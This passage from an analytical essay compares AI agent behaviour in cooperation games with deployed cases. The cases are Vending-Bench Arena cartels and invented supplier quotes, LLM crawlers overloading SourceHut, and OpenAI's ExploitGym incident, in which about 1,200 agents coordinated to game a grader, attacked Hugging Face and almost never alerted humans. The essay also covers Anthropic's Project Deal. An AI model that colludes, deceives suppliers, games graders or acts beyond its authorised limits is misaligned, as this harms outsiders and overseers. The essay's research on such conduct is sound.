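|---|---|---|
| Invented supplier quotes | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Honest about prices, as far as Andon Labs found | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, in the June games |

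A test of willingness to cooperate with rivals might have separated the left-hand column from the right, but it would not have shown the difference between the rows. A firm that cared mainly about honesty to suppliers could have chosen wrongly by avoiding Opus 4.8 because of its cartels and buying Opus 5.5 instead.

No published study seems to have measured the same models in standard games and in the Arena and correlated the results. At least two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have played both *CoopEval* and Vending-Bench, but two are far too few to show whether the rankings agree. Even with more models, the Arena's changing line-ups would complicate such a study, because a model can't accept an invitation to collude if it never receives one. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving every model the same scripted rivals, with the same offers at the same points in the year, and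 measuring the share of offers it accepts and the share of promises it keeps.

### How much weight the results can bear

The most obvious objection to the Arena results is that the prompt told the models to care only about the bank balance. A human manager given the same instruction might also fix prices. Many operators will give agents a profit target, so the prompt is not far-fetched, but a sensible operator would add some rules of conduct. There is some evidence that this would help. TechRepublic reports that in a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation across the models tested. The Arena results are best read as showing what models do when the operator leaves ethics to them. Even then, different models given the same kind of goal behaved very differently, so the prompt can't be the whole cause.

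There are few runs partly because they are expensive. One solo year with Opus 5.5 costs $476 in fees, so its six runs cost nearly $2,900. Outsiders can't easily add more, because Andon Labs had not published runnable code for the test as of May 2026, according to the open-source project elizaOS, which built its own version from the original paper. Nearly all the evidence about the Arena therefore comes from Andon Labs' interpretation of its own logs, which press reports repeat without confirming.

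The agents also knew, at least some of the time, that the business wasn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. *CoopEval*'s players presumably knew that their points were worthless too, but the most harmful thing they could do was press a button marked with a letter. An agent that lies to a simulated supplier might be honest with a real one, just as people who bluff at poker can be honest in business. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder doubts this comparison because it is less clear for models than for people that they separate simulation from reality reliably enough for the difference to restrain them.

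Fable 5's behaviour doesn't settle the disagreement. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but proposed it later in the same run. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If the model treated all simulated acts as inconsequential, we would not expect it to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the act rather than on how much harm it would do. This could be tested by making price-fixing easier to detect, which should reduce it if Andon Labs is right, even if the money stays imaginary.

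In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit, with real money and real customers. One business, which sells same-day funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503. The real money answers the objection about simulation, but the businesses range from funeral programmes to translation, so the models have few prices they could fix together. The benchmark should therefore be better evidence of how agents treat customers than of how they treat competitors.

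## Deployed agents, shared resources and real consequences

The customers in the Arena are simulated, so no real person paid the higher prices. Real people did gain or lose something in three cases outside simulations, which doesn't happen in the games. Programs that collect text for AI models have overloaded small websites, agents in a cybersecurity test have worked together to attack another company, and Anthropic's employees have let agents trade their belongings.

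### Crawlers on a small code-hosting site

SourceHut hosts the code of open-source software projects. In early 2025 its founder wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) that, for several months, he had spent between 20% and 100% of his time each week holding off crawlers that gather text for language models. These programs follow links and download the pages they find. He reported that the site still had dozens of brief outages a week, important work was delayed by weeks or months, and his countermeasures sometimes affected real users.

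Crawlers strain such a site because it has far more pages than people ever read. For example, it can have a page for each file in each saved version of a project, showing who last changed each line. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 saved versions can have up to 10 million of these pages. A crawler that follows every link requests them all, and DeVault lists them among the pages that take a lot of server resources.

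The shared resources are the server's capacity and the time of the people who keep it running. The crawlers' operators gained text, while the burden fell on SourceHut and its users. Ryabitsev-Prime, who posts on the Linux kernel project's social network and helps run its servers, listed overscraping with overfishing and overgrazing, and has supported DeVault's account from experience.

The comparison with fishing only partly holds. A server recovers as soon as the traffic stops, and capacity that nobody uses today doesn't add to tomorrow's. Crawling is therefore more like Mori and Johnson's overload game, in which the same capacity is available every round. Fishers who empty a lake lose their later catches, whereas an operator that has copied a site already has most of what it wanted. If all the operators are still better off after crawling at full speed, they are burdening others rather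 than facing a social dilemma among themselves.

It can become a dilemma if sites respond with barriers that hinder every crawler. DeVault (2025) writes in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut had put part of its services behind Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before showing the page. SourceHut's terms allowed automated collection for archives and open-access research, so a barrier like this can also burden collectors who follow the rules.

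DeVault's account doesn't suggest that a language model chose which pages to request. A crawler can be an ordinary program whose operator decides how fast it runs and whether it obeys robots.txt, the file that lists pages a site's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. DeVault says these crawlers ignored it. The outages are therefore evidence about the people who configured the crawlers rather than about how a model behaves when it has a choice. DeVault doesn't name the operators or explain how he knew the text was for language models.

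Willis and colleagues' experiment, in which selfish instructions took over in large groups, resembles this case most closely, because their users also chose a strategy in advance and a program carried it out. Borah's results suggest capping each agent's share, but Borah's program could always identify which agent was taking the money. The crawlers DeVault observed used tens of thousands of internet addresses, none of which made more than one request in any period he measured. Ryabitsev-Prime also found that thousands of addresses made it hard to slow the crawlers down. No testbed let one player pose as thousands, so none shows whether a cap would work against such a player.

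### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Language models did make their own choices in a series of events at OpenAI in summer 2026. One event was an overload much like SourceHut's. On July 4, sustained heavy traffic from agents under test knocked out a service for installing software, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. As with a collapsed lake in GovSim, we can't tell from the outage alone whether the agents failed to foresee it or didn't care.

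OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7. For one of them, an evaluation of hacking ability called ExploitGym, it launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own task, and OpenAI intended them to work alone, but about 1,200 used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

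These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so their interactions were close to self-play.

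The agents mostly shared information. Wijk and colleagues counted 37,386 messages that shared findings or ideas, 19,261 that asked questions or made requests, and 3,810 that coordinated work. Explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for the same help, were rare.

The agents also divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large budget of computing time sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to keep others from interfering with their work.

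These rules worked unevenly. In one team, only one agent was supposed to write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent complains that another group's constant updates were blocking its team's queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause.

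The board itself became congested as agents posted so many top-level messages that the list of them grew to 14 megabytes. One agent created a personal mailbox to reduce the clutter, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. By July 13 the investigators could tag 19,504 messages as using mailboxes. These agents relieved the congestion by copying a useful habit without any general agreement, whereas agents in GovSim protected a shared resource by agreeing on limits in conversation.

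### Was it a social dilemma?

Most of what happened on the board was probably not a social dilemma. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and shared the aim of getting the automated grader to pass them anyway. One agent's pass didn't reduce another's chance of passing. An agent that posted a useful discovery lost almost nothing and might get a better idea in return, so even a selfish agent had reason to share.

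The reasons the agents gave for joining the attack fit this account. The investigators had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent. It labeled 97 as interested in information about the grader, 25 as acting on a direct assignment, and 21 as wanting to help or repay other agents. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

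Agents could still have worked only on their own tasks and left the general research to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, although some agents did stay focused on their own tasks.

A real dilemma arose when the group needed an experiment that could ruin the task of whichever agent ran it. This resembles the volunteer game in *Coopshift*. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and running the experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. A selfish agent would refuse, because it would lose 0.02 expected passes, even though the others would gain three in total.

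Several agents volunteered, often when they had little computing time left. Some of their experiments could produce results only after they had stopped running and could no longer benefit. GPT-4o, as king in Borah's game, did the opposite in its last round.

However, many volunteers believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did, so they had almost nothing to lose by volunteering. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to take part after reasoning that its prospects were probably near zero already. Another promised to run an experiment, tried to postpone it by two hours and apparently gave in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had proposed one series of experiments withdrew its own experiment shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high. The agents seem to have been most generous when they had little to lose, so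 their volunteering is weak evidence of how they would behave with more at stake.

The agents were also wrong about the payoffs. They believed the grader would check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the joint effort didn't improve their scores. In a matrix game the prompt states the payoffs, but here an analyst who knew the true payoffs would have found no reason for the agents to cooperate, and would have predicted their behaviour badly.

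Very few agents abstained from the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised it as malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". Some objected only to particular actions. One agent asked the board before emailing a stranger for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as manipulative. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

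A high cooperation rate in self-play would have correctly predicted how these agents treated one another, but would have been badly misleading about how they treated Hugging Face. Like the cartels in Vending-Bench, the agents helped one another in ways that harmed an outsider.

Training may be part of the cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that the habit of collaborating spread to situations where the tool was unavailable. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on, though the overall rate stayed roughly constant. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the collaboration.

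In every testbed described so far, the experimenter decided who the players were and how they could interact. None had agents that were supposed to act alone but formed a group anyway. These experiments test how agents behave once they are in a group, so they can't predict whether agents will form one.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look more public-spirited or better organised than they were.

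### Agents that trade for different people

Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* is closer to what commercial agents might do for ordinary users. Claude agents bought and sold real goods for the company's employees in a Slack channel. A program selected agents at random, and each could post an item for sale, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the agents did not ask their owners for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and employees exchanged goods according to only one of them.

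According to ForkLog, 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and the team used the answers to write a prompt for each agent. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s ‘Project Deal’ Proves Agent‑to‑Agent Commerce Works* reports 186 trades worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees had listed more than 500 items, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. If each deal covered one item, at most 37% of the items sold.

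The share of worthwhile trades that took place would be a better measure of cooperation than the 37% of items that sold, because there may have been no demand for the rest. If a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $25, any price in between leaves both better off, and if they fail to agree, they miss out on a combined gain of $10. The interviews recorded target prices, so Anthropic may be able to estimate how many such trades the agents missed.

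This kind of bargaining isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side has a move that is best whatever the other does. If the seller won't go below $24, the buyer is better off accepting than walking away. The nearest equivalents are the two splitting games that Piche and colleagues used.

Stronger models got better prices and outcomes in Anthropic's market, according to Particle.news. But in Trust-and-Split, a small model beat a much larger one after training against it. General ability may decide who does better when neither side has trained for the contest, but a ranking based on it could fail to predict the winner once somebody trains an agent to win.

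Particle.news also reports that the agents' starting instructions had little effect on whether an item sold or at what price. Willis and colleagues found that instructions changed cooperation a great deal. The results may differ because they compared prosocial with selfish instructions and measured cooperation directly, whereas Anthropic's employees chose a negotiating style and the outcome was a sale or a price. A modest effect would also be hard to detect with only 69 people.

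Unlike in the testbeds, each agent in the experiment represented a different person, who had their own wishes and goods to gain or lose. Trading real goods also has actual consequences, whereas multiplying the payoffs in a prompt changes only what the model reads. But the traders all worked for the company that made the agents, and as colleagues who would meet again, they had less reason than strangers to deceive one another.

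The four versions of the market can't show whether real consequences changed the agents' behaviour unless the agents could tell which version was real. The versions also differed in the models they used, so a difference between the real market and the others could have come from the models.

### Why incidents can't give a cooperation rate

Incident reports rarely count the cases in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often agents cause problems. DeVault noticed the crawlers that caused outages, but he would have had no reason to write about one that followed robots.txt and requested one page a minute. Agents also cooperate without incident. Fortune (2026) describes a space on Hugging Face's site where people can add their agents, which coordinate through a shared message board, but nobody investigates the routine activity there.

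The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented, but the share of agents that joined it still depends on which agents an analyst counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| All that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All that OpenAI launched | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |

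The figure in the last row is based on reading "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000. Most of those agents never used the board, and some ran on other models, so 3.5% doesn't mean that the rest refused to attack. The first row covers agents that had already spent hours in a group devoted to cheating. None of the three figures is a sensible forecast for a different set of agents.

It is also unclear what should count as cooperation. An agent that joined was cooperating with its peers while harming Hugging Face and breaking OpenAI's rules. The agent that stayed out would score 0% or 100%, depending on whether the analyst measured cooperation with its peers or with everyone else.

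Incidents also lack a control group, meaning comparable agents that differ only in the supposed cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often had impossible tasks, a lot of computing time, training in collaboration and messages from other agents, all at once. They also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part. But hard tasks keep agents working for longer, so it is hard to tell from the data whether agents took part because their task was impossible or because they had more time to find the board.

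OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. It compared its plain research set-up with the instructions and software used in its products. In preliminary experiments, the product set-up could reduce these attempts more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, tests in the research set-up were a very poor guide to how often deployed agents would make such attempts. However, the evaluation does not measure whether agents cooperate with one another.

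### Records that would allow a comparison

To compare deployed agents with agents in a game, operators would have to record ordinary interactions as carefully as harmful ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigators to find out which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether copies of a model colluded. Calculating a cooperation rate requires the same facts about interactions in which nothing went wrong.

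| What to record | At a code-hosting site | In a system with many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every opportunity | All automated requests, including those from polite crawlers | All agents launched, including those that never met another |
| The choice | The page requested, and whether the site had asked crawlers to avoid it | What the agent knew and which actions it could take |
| Identity | The operator behind each address | The model version and a permanent label for each agent |
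| Conditions | The crawler's speed and settings | The prompt, tools, visible history, time budget and safeguards |
| Cost to others | Computing time used and failed visits by other users | Losses to other agents and to outsiders |

Some of this already exists. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and, for 99 of them, could identify the agent probably responsible. But OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs that an agent had used the board. A random sample of transcripts from the other agents would show how many had similar tasks and as much time but never looked for other agents, and how many gave up on an impossible task.

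Identity may be the hardest item to record when agents belong to different companies. Even on the board, an agent once accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but the investigators counted only 429 signed messages by July 13. A marketplace could require signatures from the start, but a public website can't easily make crawlers identify themselves.

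The records would have to be extensive, because serious defections may be rare. If an agent defects once in every 1,000 opportunities, an operator needs about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defection. To distinguish that agent reliably from one that defects twice as often, the operator would need roughly 23,500 records from each. Both figures assume that the opportunities are independent, which they are not when agents read one another's messages, so the true numbers would be higher.

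Operators could also create a control condition by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group of agents. A marketplace might cap how much of a shared service half its agents can use, or show half of them a longer history of dealings. If a testbed had already tried the same change, operators could use the logs to check whether cooperation moved in the same direction as in the testbed.
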